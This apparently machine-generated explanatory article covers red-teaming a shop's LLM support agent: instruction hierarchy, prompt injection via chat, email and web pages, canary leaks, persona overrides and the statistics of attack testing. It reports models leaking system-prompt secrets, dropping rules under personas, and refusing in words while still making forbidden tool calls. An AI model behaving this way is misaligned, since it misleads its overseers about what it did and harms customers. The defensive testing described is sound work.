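# Red-teaming an LLM harness before release when its model has known jailbreak weaknesses

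## What a harness is, and what leaked canaries and obeyed personas reveal about its model

Red-teaming a language-model product means attacking it before release to learn what harm an outsider could do through it. A large language model (LLM) on its own only takes in and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that turns it into a product: instructions, tools, memory, permissions, filters and logging. Developers often pick a model with known weaknesses. It may reveal secrets from its instructions when a user presses it, or drop its rules when a user gives it a character to play, and still be the cheapest model that does the job. The developers need to know whether the harness keeps those weaknesses from doing damage, which they can't learn by testing the model alone.

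Suppose an online shop is about to release a support agent. The agent answers customers in a chat window, looks up orders in a database, issues refunds through a tool, and reads and answers customer email. It can also open web pages, such as a courier's tracking page. The shop built it on a cheap model that had already failed two probes. In one, the model revealed a secret string from its instructions. In the other, it adopted a character that a tester proposed and stopped following the shop's rules. The agent's system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, comes before the user's messages and should take priority over them. It includes two rules. The agent may discuss an order only with the customer who placed it, and it may refund at most $100 per order, within 30 days of delivery, unless a member of staff approves more.

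### How a harness turns text into actions

Programmers have long called scripts that run code under controlled conditions a test harness, and machine-learning researchers call the software that puts a model through a benchmark an evaluation harness. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines the newer sense by four requirements: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; an interface to tools; active management of what the model reads; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. De Macedo wrote with coding agents in mind, but the definition fits a support agent equally well. A product whose only control is a sentence in the system prompt does not meet it. Companies can still ship such a product, but it needs attack testing more than most.

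When a customer asks where a parcel is, the harness first assembles an input from the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the earlier turns of the conversation, the new question and perhaps a passage from the shop's help pages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes the input as a list of messages, each with some content and a role that records where it came from. The application, not the model, sets each role. Software then converts the list into tokens, units about the size of a word or smaller, with special markers between the messages. The model receives the shop's rules, the customer's question and the help page as one continuous stream.

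The model answers with more tokens, which can form a reply to the customer or name a tool and its arguments, such as the order lookup and an order number. The model has no direct access to the database. The harness parses the output, runs any tool call with the shop's own credentials, appends the result to the list as a tool message and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer. If the order record points to a courier, the harness may fetch the tracking page in the next round and add its text to the model's input, regardless of who wrote it.

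So strangers' text ends up beside the shop's rules, but every action still has to pass through ordinary code. The developer can put a deterministic check in that code, a rule enforced outside the model. For example, a refund function can reject any sum above $100, regardless of why the model called it.

### Why the ranking of instructions is only learned

The *Model Spec* gives each instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's own root and system rules come first, then the developer, then the user, then defaults that context can override. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher up grants it. (The naming is awkward. In OpenAI's scheme a "system" message comes from OpenAI, and the shop's system prompt travels as a "developer" message. It should outrank the customer in any case.)

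Older software enforces this sort of separation mechanically. If a database receives a customer's name through a parameterised query, it can never execute that name as a command. Language models have no counterpart, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that computation marks some of them as commands and others as data.

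Models instead rely on a habit learned in training. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as a stranger's text, so they used examples to train models to rank instructions. For cases where lower-priority instructions fitted the higher ones, they split a request, such as one for a poem of a certain length in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. Where the instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. This improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against system prompt extraction by 63% and its resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also began to refuse some harmless requests.

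Training of this kind clearly helps, but the behavior it teaches is only a tendency and may not extend to conflicts unlike those in the training data. OpenAI says in the *Model Spec* that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. A cheap model from another developer may have had little or no such training.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models internally represent who is speaking, which the ranking depends on. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each role's markers in turn and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the text was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then marked an entire conversation about gardening as user text. The classifier still gave passages written in the style of the model's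 own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text, so the style had outweighed the markers. The measure also predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, 2% succeeded where the classifier found the least confusion and 70% where it found the most.

Better labels alone would not be enough, because the same sentence can be information in one conversation and an instruction in another, as *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out. Say an email asks the shop to send a replacement to a new address. If an employee wants a summary of the email, the agent should just report that request. If the employee tells the agent to deal with the email, the request becomes something to act on, so the shop cannot strip every request out of its mail. Some researchers want to build the distinction between data and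 instructions into the model. *ASIDE* (2025) applies a fixed rotation to the numerical representation of each token that counts as data, which standard models don't do. For products built on standard models, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice but not as a hard security boundary.

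### The canary leak and the persona override

A canary is a unique, harmless string that a tester plants in a place it should never leave, so that its appearance elsewhere shows a leak. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code into the system prompt of each model they tested, with an order never to reveal it. An AI agent directed by a researcher then tried to persuade each model to reveal the code, and most did.

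Checking for a leak needs no judgement, because the exact string either appears in an answer or does not. A leak shows only that the model put a user's request above an explicit instruction from the developer at least once. Serpa and colleagues add that the model might guard a string more closely if the prompt called it a credit-card number, and that a leak does not show how the model would respond to requests for harmful content. Exact matching also misses a code that is split up or disguised. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) therefore also count near-verbatim and equivalent wording as leakage, including text that an attacker pieces together from several answers.

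In a product, the canary leak threatens confidentiality, most obviously that of the system prompt. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret at all. Leaking a password in the prompt is a direct loss, but the harm from leaking a rule depends on how the rule is enforced. A customer who learns the shop's $100 refund limit gains almost nothing if the refund function enforces it, but if the limit exists only in the prompt, the customer now knows which instruction to talk the model out of following.

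A model that leaks a protected code cannot be relied on to protect order records and emails, which pass through the same stream of text. But it cannot leak a record that the harness never passes to it. The shop can test whether the harness withholds the right records by planting one canary in a fictitious customer's order and another in a staff-only email. If either string appears in a chat with someone who should not see it, the harness fetched a record that it should have withheld.

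A persona override is a failure in which the model adopts a character that a user proposes and stops following the developer's rules. Playing a character can be acceptable. The *Model Spec* lets a user ask the model to talk like a pirate, and the shop might not object. But it also tells the model not to let a lower-ranking message confuse it into adopting another persona when that message bears on higher-ranking rules.

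Personas may work so well partly because of how models write. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examined role-play requests for harmful content on two small open models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Mistral-7B. In Falcon-Mamba, the role-play left an internal trace distinct from the one that governs refusal. When the experimenters strengthened refusal, the model would begin to decline, but the character, still in the context, then drew the rest of the answer back towards the harmful content. Strengthening refusal and suppressing the persona together lowered the attack success rate on Mistral from 86.0% to 51.0%. These figures do not carry over to the shop, because the study tested requests for harmful content, not refunds. The pattern still matters for scoring, because a tester who reads only the first line of an answer may record a refusal that the model went on to abandon.

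Rules that appear only in the system prompt, such as the shop's refund limit or its ban on discussing other people's orders, hold only while the model stays in its assigned role. A persona override can therefore disable them, so the shop moves the rules that matter into code. Leaks require a different fix, which is to keep secrets and other customers' records out of the model's context.

### Jailbreak, injection and leakage

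Security writers disagree about how prompt injection relates to jailbreaking. Willison (2024), who coined the term prompt injection, insists that the two are different. His definitions, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, say that injection attacks an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the model's safety filters. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, however, classes jailbreaking as a form of injection. Testers can resolve much of this disagreement by recording an attack's route separately from its result.

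In a prompt injection, the model obeys untrusted text as an instruction. The injection is direct if the user types that text, and indirect if it arrives in a document, web page or tool result. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training or rules forbid. System-prompt leakage is the disclosure of the developer's instructions or something in them. One attack can fit several of these terms, because injection describes the route and leakage describes the result. A customer who uses a persona to get the agent past the refund rules has carried out a direct injection and a jailbreak without leaking anything. An email that makes the agent quote its instructions in a reply is an indirect injection that causes leakage. Nayan and colleagues warn that success at one of these aims does not establish success at another, so a shop that has tested only for leaks knows little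 about whether its agent will follow the refund rules.

### The shop's threat model

A threat model lists what is worth protecting, who might attack it and what counts as harm. The shop's assets are its money, which the refund tool can pay out; its customers' names, addresses, purchases and correspondence; its mailbox, which can send messages in the shop's name; and its commitments, since a customer may hold the shop to whatever the agent promises. The system prompt is a lesser asset, as long as it contains no passwords.

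| Attacker | Way in | Feedback on an attempt | Likely aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Types in the chat window (direct injection) | Sees every answer at once | An undue refund, a binding promise, another customer's data, the system prompt |
| Email sender | Writes to the shop's address (indirect injection) | Sees a reply, if the agent sends one | Other people's correspondence, an email in the shop's name, a refund |
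| Supplier of a web page | Writes or alters a page that the agent opens (indirect injection) | Usually sees only that a visit took place | Customer data in a web request, a bad link in an answer |

The feedback matters because it allows adaptive attacks, in which the attacker revises the attack based on the system's answers. The customer can do this repeatedly. The supplier of a web page gets almost no feedback, but one poisoned page can reach every customer whose question leads the agent there. The email sender needs neither an account nor an order. David C relays a rule of thumb that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to a refund tool.

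For the shop, harm means a refund that breaks the policy, a customer's data shown to someone with no right to it, an unwanted email caused by an outsider, a promise or price the shop never authorised, or a working credential in an answer. Testers can check for several of these in the payment records and outgoing mail log, without judging the agent's tone. Talking like a pirate does no harm if the agent still refuses the refund, but paying a refund that breaks the policy is harm even if the agent apologises and cites the policy correctly.

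### What a red-team pass is

A red-team "pass" here means one complete, recorded round of attack testing on a fixed version of the product, whether or not the product succeeds. It ends in a release decision. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* distinguishes security red teaming, which looks for breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability, from content red teaming, which looks for unwanted output, including promises made on the owner's behalf. A pass has to combine both. NVIDIA uses the findings in its release decisions and postpones the release of models that fall short.

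A capability benchmark gives a model fixed tasks and reports how many it completes. An average is fine for that, because a support agent that answers 95% of ordinary questions well is useful. But an attacker looks for the other 5% and keeps returning to it. NVIDIA also notes that developers can train or patch a model against a security benchmark's published questions, so even a full score does not show that the model is secure, though a low score does reveal weaknesses.

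An ordinary penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems, comes closer, and the shop also needs one for its database, its logins and the interfaces behind its tools. Penetration testers can often reproduce a flaw at will, and a programmer can often fix its cause. But the shop's model samples its answers, so a message that fails once may work later, and no correction to the model is certain to remove the weakness. David C rates the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. Red-teamers can examine that case with a worst-case model test, in which they assume the attacker has fully subverted the model and check what the harness would still let it do. For the shop, the tester calls the refund function directly with $5,000 and someone else's order number, and checks whether the code issues the refund.

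The version has to stay fixed because the result applies only to that version. A new tool, a rewritten system prompt or a new model is a retest trigger, a change that makes an earlier pass out of date. Some triggers come from outside the shop. Serpa and colleagues reached their models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, and they caution that the same model name may later lead to a different version. A shop that rents its cheap model this way should record which version it tested and find out how it would learn of a change.

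## What successful and failed attacks can prove: the statistics of a test

If one message makes the frozen version of the shop's agent pay a $5,000 refund, that version has a weakness, however many other messages failed. A single leaked canary, of the kind that Serpa and colleagues looked for in their audit of 363 models, also shows a weakness. But if 300 messages fail, the next one may still work, and no number of failures rules that out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this use of red teaming as an "existence proof". It finds real examples of bad behavior without measuring how common they are.

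Failures are still worth counting, because they limit how often the tested attacks can succeed.

### The bound after zero successes

Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of success and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not affect the next. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run of failures is very unlikely. The tester therefore looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

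(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n once n exceeds about 30. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. For the shop, 0 successes in 300 attempts give a bound of 0.99%. Kaur (2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and finds that a bound of 1% takes 299 trials without a success, and 0.1% takes 2,995.

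An attacker can try more than once, so even a low success rate per attempt can give them a good chance of succeeding. At 1% per attempt, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table shows what an attacker could achieve if the true rate were as high as each clean run allows.

| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
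|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The shop has thousands of customers and a chat window that is always open, so 100 attempts is not many. Whether a 1% bound is good enough depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. It might be enough if the attack wrongly waives a delivery charge, but not if it reveals a customer's home address.

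The 95% means that if the rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would happen at most about one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. A tester who wants more assurance can replace 0.05 with 0.01, which raises the bound for 300 clean trials to about 1.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this flexibility for small medical trials. The tester also has to choose n in advance. A tester who sees an attack succeed and continues until 300 in a row fail cannot report those 300 as a clean test. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, derives the same formula and notes that using the results to choose when to stop requires a different, sequential method.

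A clean run of ordinary size can provide a good deal of evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. Kaur works this out for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. If the shop is unsure whether its agent fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean run of 520 lowers the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, because either rate would probably have produced no failures.

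### Repeats, near-copies and missed leaks

The shop's 300 attempts are unlikely to be independent. Testers usually write a few scenarios and run each several times, say 30 scenarios with 10 attempts each. If the agent handles a scenario the same way every time, the nine repeats add no information, so the shop has in effect run 30 trials and the bound rises from 1% to 9.5%.

Most tests fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe the overlap with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ measures how similar the results within a scenario are, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives an effective sample size. With 10 attempts per scenario and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 attempts have an effective sample size of about 158 and the bound roughly doubles to 1.9%. Kaur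 treats this as an approximation and recommends that a formal report give both the exact bound for the nominal count and a bound from a model that includes the clustering.

Repeating an attack makes the tester more likely to notice a weakness in a scenario already on the list. An attack that works one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, compared with 20% in a single try. Trying new scenarios widens the search, so a team limited to 300 attempts has to divide them between the two.

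Successful attacks also cluster. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which are models trained to write prompt injections, against the same small model. They then retrained that model separately to resist each attacker's injections. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) gives the totals as 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks. Yet the model retrained on PISmith's larger collection was weaker. The strongest of three new attacks hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model retrained on RL-Hammer's. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose them because simple attacks already worked there, but the model retrained on the larger collection also did worse in three of the four comparisons they ran.

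He et al. attribute part of the difference to repetition: an automated attacker that finds a working strategy keeps rewording it. A report of thousands of successful attacks may therefore describe only a few weaknesses, and a developer who blocks most of the wordings may still not have fixed any of those weaknesses. The shop should group successful attacks by how they worked before counting them.

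The formula also assumes that the tester notices every success. If the shop's detector catches only 70% of leaks, the 0.99% bound applies only to detected leaks, and the bound on all leaks is 0.99% divided by 0.7, or about 1.4%. With only 30 effective trials, the same detector raises the bound from 9.5% to nearly 14%. This correction assumes that the detector misses leaks at random. If it always misses leaks in Polish, for example, no number of trials will reveal them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly says to check how thoroughly a drug trial looked for side effects if it reports none.

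### Why the bound does not cover a better attacker

Here p is the success rate across the pool of attacks the tester drew from, so the bound applies only to that pool. If all 300 of the shop's attempts were chat messages in English, they put no limit on what a poisoned tracking page could do, and more trials of the same kind would not either. Kaur states more generally that without some assumption linking the test inputs to the real ones, a clean test result places no upper bound on harm from real inputs.

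Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real users. The test requests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This shows only that the tests do not resemble ordinary use, which they were not meant to resemble. It is harder to check whether they resemble real attacks, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attack traffic.

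A skilled attacker also adapts, which breaks the assumption of independence. If an expert sends 100 messages, each shaped by the answer to the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start again, with no shared notes. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, uses the same rule and gives each adaptive attack a fixed budget. Under this rule, if three experts each spend a day attacking the support agent and all fail, that counts as three trials with no successes, and the formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the success rate of such a campaign.

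The formula makes expert testing look almost worthless because it ignores how good the experts are. Kaur's remedy is to include a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. The shop could build one by copying its agent and moving the refund limit from the code back into the system prompt. Suppose, using Kaur's illustrative figures, that a campaign breaks a weak agent 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the agent is weak rather than acceptable by nine. A fixed list of prompts that succeed 0.1% of the time against a weak agent and 0.05% against an acceptable one would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence. But if the expert campaign also breaks acceptable agents 85% of the time, it barely distinguishes them from weak ones, and even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than the single failure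 in the first example.

The control has to resemble the product closely, since an attack can also fail because the model was too incompetent to carry it out. Even after a well-calibrated campaign, an attacker with more time or a new idea could still succeed. This is why the worst-case model test is needed, as it doesn't depend on estimating how likely the model is to comply with an attack.

### Per attempt, per task and within k attempts

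An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester states its denominator. Suppose the shop runs its 30 scenarios 10 times each and 6 of the 300 attempts succeed, a per-attempt rate of 2%. If all six successes came from one scenario, the attacker reached the goal in 1 of 30 scenarios, or 3%. If they came from six different scenarios, the per-scenario rate is 20%. The per-attempt rate doesn't distinguish the first case, which points to a single vulnerability, from the second, which points to a general weakness.

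Published figures often leave unclear how many responses were harmful, as opposed to how many prompts produced one. The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which Kaur examines, reports a harmful response to 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful response, but not how often a user sending such prompts would receive one.

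An attacker with a fixed number of tries cares about a third figure, the chance of at least one success within k attempts. *Cortex* estimates it from recorded results with a standard method, which calculates the probability that k of the recorded attempts, picked at random, include a success. If one of ten attempts on a scenario worked, a random five of them include it half the time, so the estimated chance of success within five attempts is 50%.

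Predicting the result of more attempts than were recorded is riskier, because some scenarios are easier to break than others. An average success rate of 1% could mean that each attempt has a 1% chance in every scenario, so 100 attempts at each would break 63% of them. It could also mean that one scenario in a hundred breaks every time and the rest never do, so 100 attempts at each would break only 1%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this variation, using 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to predict how many would break within 1,000. In its model, when the number of attempts rises from n to N, the share of requests still unbroken is multiplied by (n/N)^α, where α describes how the chance of success varies between requests. If α is 0.4, 30% unbroken after 100 attempts becomes 12%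 after 1,000.

The predictions missed by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treated each request's observed success rate as its true rate, missed by 12. It assumed that a request with no success in 100 attempts would never succeed, which is the mistake the zero-success bound guards against. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse with more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the lettering of a request did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt and better by the fifteenth. A team that tests each attack once could easily focus on one that is less effective over repeated attempts.

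Some researchers count an attack as successful only if all k attempts work, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does. This measures how reliable the attack is, and the success rate falls as k grows. The chance of at least one success rises with k, and only that chance measures the risk to a shop that loses money the first time an attack obtains a refund.

Mixing these measures has produced some misleading comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The newer method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the older one had one. A request that succeeds just 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sent plain requests with no jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a highly random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged harmful.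 The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%, though with a different judge. Much of the success credited to jailbreak methods may therefore have come from repeated tries.

When the shop compares its agent before and after a fix, it should use the same scenarios, number of attempts and scoring for both versions. *PACE* (2026), a study of permission controls for agents, does not pool success rates from different benchmarks, because each defines success differently.

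### Scoring by string, by effect and by a judge

Every figure so far depends on a person or program judging which attempts succeeded. With a canary, an exact match shows that an attempt succeeded, since a random code will practically never appear in an answer by accident.

String matching works much less well when the string is ordinary language. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, describes a tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. According to the review, typical pattern-matching scorers detect about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless answers. If 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, such a scorer flags 45 of the 50 successes and 285 of the 950 failures, so only about one flag in seven is correct.

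Scoring an attack by its effect, such as a refund in the payment records, avoids most of this. For a data leak, the shop can plant a canary, which is a unique string, and check whether it reaches an outside address that the testers control. Dreadnode's *Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)*, documentation for a commercial testing tool, describes a version that also searches the agent's tool calls and output, and decodes common encodings before looking for a match.

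The agent's replies are a poor guide to whether an attack succeeded. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models simulated tools in settings such as finance and pharmacy, then attacked them with personas and other jailbreaks. They scored the tool calls with fixed rules and searched the final answer separately for a refusal. All six models sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden call anyway. The models did this 219 times even when the system prompt told them to check that each action was authorised. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) and *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same mismatch in other models. A tester who read only the shop agent's replies could therefore record a refusal when the agent had issued the refund.

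Cartagena and Teixeira counted attempted calls, whether or not anything blocked them. When they switched on code that blocked forbidden calls, less private data leaked, but the models attempted such calls just as often. The shop should therefore record both attempted and completed calls. If the model attempts a $5,000 refund, the model has failed, and if the refund goes through, the harness has failed too. The shop should also record technical faults separately, as *PACE* does by reporting them as their own rate, because a refund that failed when the tool timed out is no evidence of a defence.

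Some harms don't show up in any record. For example, whether the agent promised a customer a discount the shop never authorised depends on the meaning of what it wrote. Testers often use a second model, called a judge, to read such answers and classify whether the attack worked. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of its flags were correct. For three small general-purpose models, 81% to 94% of flags were correct, but the models caught only 6%, 17% and 65% of the harmful answers. Gao did not tune their instructions, so better wording might help. Still, if the judge that caught 17% had scored the shop's 300 clean attempts, the bound would be nearly 6% instead of 1%.

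*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) used 6,642 human labels to test automated judges on answers produced by attacks, and found the judges only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy over a whole test would probably be higher, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But errors on flagged answers matter most, because those answers make up the reported success rate. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so taking a vote among several judges is not a reliable fix.

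False alarms also build up over repeated attempts, as real successes do. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such answers, even if the agent never fails. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that tries many variations had the highest success rate before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. They advise collecting several flagged answers for each request before calling it broken.

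A common correction multiplies the reported success rate by the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. Gao notes that this doesn't account for harmful answers the judge missed. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate equals the true rate times the judge's detection rate, plus the share of harmless answers times its false-alarm rate. The detection and false-alarm rates can both differ between systems. In their example, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. A rewritten system prompt could change the agent's style enough to shift the measured rate in the same way. So when testing each version for unauthorised promises, the shop should have a person read every flagged answer and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

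## Audits of bare models: canary leaks, persona overrides and other known weaknesses

The shop learned of its model's two weaknesses before it had built much around it. Tests of bare models, meaning models without a product's tools, filters or permissions, cost little, and outsiders publish many of them. They help the shop decide which attacks to try on the finished agent. But they leave out the harness, so they can't show whether an attack would lead to a refund.

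### The audit of 363 models

Serpa and colleagues took the list of models on OpenRouter, removed batch services and duplicates, and froze the remaining 363 entries on 6 October 2026. Earlier studies of this kind had covered two to ten models. Every model received the same 16-character code and the same system prompt, which forbade revealing the code even through translation, poetry or games. A researcher used a chat to direct the attacker, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ran inside the coding agent OpenCode. A local server passed the attacker's messages to each model and recorded a "capture" only if the exact code came back. It also blanked out the code before the attacker saw the answer, so a code obtained from one model could not contaminate the next test.

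Of the 363 models listed, 296 revealed the code and 50 answered without revealing it. The other 17 took no real part because they returned errors, produced only audio or images, or required an age check. The "eight in ten" in the paper's title is the share of all 363 models that revealed the code. Among the 346 that could answer, the share is 86%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the attacker, was also among the models that revealed the code.

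A model left the audit as soon as it revealed the code, so each new technique was tested only on models that had resisted the earlier ones.

| Phase | Reachable models still holding the code | First captures |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques chosen in advance | 346 | 234 |
| Techniques from a search of the literature | 112 | 2 |
| Agent working alone for about 5.5 hours | 110 | 59 |
| Researcher steering the agent | 51 | 1 |

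This design finds weak models quickly, but it cannot rank the techniques. A request to translate the instructions into French came first and broke 116 of the 346 models (34%). A request to rewrite them in simpler English then broke 67 of the remaining 230 or fewer (at least 29%). Those models had already withstood the French request, so the English one might have done better if it had gone first. The design cannot rank languages either. Including four models released after the freeze, 170 of 300 captures involved a language other than English, and 119 of those involved French, largely because the agent tried French before the others. To rank techniques or languages, Serpa and colleagues would have had to try each one on every model several times, in a balanced order, which they leave for later work.

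The table also shows that a run of failed attacks can mislead testers. Techniques from the literature broke only 2 of 112 models, and a tester could reasonably have stopped there and listed the other 110 as resistant. The agent then broke 59 of them in an afternoon, 50 of them with further variations on translating, localising or paraphrasing the prompt in other languages. In the final phase, about 2,700 conversations, some with forged system messages or a persona, produced only one capture. The zero-success bound does not apply to these conversations because the attack was adaptive.

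### What a capture implies

Serpa and colleagues argue that a capture proves that the model revealed the secret in at least one conversation, but proves nothing about other models of the same size or from the same company. They also argue that, because the model put a user's request above the developer's order in that conversation, a developer who builds on it cannot count on the system prompt staying private or always prevailing. In their view, a model that kept the secret has resisted only the techniques the attacker tried, though they allow that surviving the pressure that broke the other models suggests a stronger ranking of instructions.

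A finding about one model may not apply to other versions of it. In the audit, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 revealed the code, while the earlier GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.5 did not. Claude Opus 4.8 revealed it and Claude Opus 5 did not. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the audit counted a single successful conversation as a capture and did not systematically repeat its attempts. Even so, the shop can't assume that a newer version of its model won't have the weakness.

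The 86% is also not the chance that a typical product runs on a leaky model, because the catalogue covers only one marketplace, lists many versions of the same model families and counts a rarely used role-play model as much as a popular one. The result for the shop's own model is more useful to it than the total.

### Leaks that canaries miss

In the audit, the attacker wanted the code itself. Developers often use a canary as a tracer instead, hiding it in the system prompt and assuming that anyone who extracts the prompt will also extract the canary. Gakh and Bahsi (2025) found in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* that this assumption can fail almost completely.

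Researchers built a document-reading assistant on GPT-3.5 Turbo and assembled 11,000 attack messages in 11 classes, keeping only messages that reliably extracted the assistant's instructions. They then tested the canary checks of two open-source detection tools, Vigil and Rebuff. Each tool puts a canary, a random string wrapped in special characters, at the top of the system prompt and raises an alarm if the string appears in an answer. Vigil's check caught none of the leaks and Rebuff's caught at most 1% in any class, because the assistant revealed its instructions but left out the canary.

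Moving the string into the middle of the instructions barely helped. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model mistook Vigil's wrapping characters for comment marks and did not treat either tool's string as part of its instructions. They then added a sentence to Rebuff's version telling the model that the string was a secret, to be included only if someone asked for its instructions. With that sentence added, the check caught 72% of leaks overall, and between 41% and 94% depending on the class. It did worst on plain requests, so dividing the bound by 0.72 would understate the risk from an attacker who simply asks.

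GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and the shop's model may treat a canary differently. The shop can check by making a test copy of its agent deliberately leak the text containing the canary in full, in summary and in translation, and counting how often the alarm goes off.

Checking only for the exact string also misses partial leaks. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro is one of the 50 models counted as keeping the code, but it leaked part of it, and Serpa and colleagues found behavior that an attacker might use to recover the secret indirectly. Nayan and colleagues measured leakage while their own defence was running. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was at most 0.01 by exact match but reached 0.09 by substring match.

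The shop can catch more leaks by planting several canaries of different kinds. If the refund rules, the privacy rules and the tool descriptions each contain their own code, the shop can detect a partial leak and tell which part leaked. The tool descriptions need a code because, as Gakh and Bahsi observed, some attacks extract them along with the instructions. Each code should appear without decorative brackets, in a sentence that the model has a reason to repeat. An invented form number for refunds above $100 would work.

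A paraphrase may drop the form number, so the shop also needs a canary that survives rewording. It could add a harmless rule that exists nowhere else, such as "Orders to Velmora ship in green boxes", where Velmora is a fictional town. An answer that connects Velmora with green boxes reveals a leak, whatever its wording or language. Searching for the town's name will find many such answers, and a person or a judge model can look for the rest.

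The shop can catch partial codes by searching for fragments long enough that they rarely appear by accident. A 16-character code contains 14 three-character fragments. If each character is one of 62 letters and digits, an ordinary 2,000-character answer has up to a 12% chance of containing one by accident. With six-character fragments, the chance falls below one in a million. The search should cover the whole conversation, since an attacker can collect pieces over several answers.

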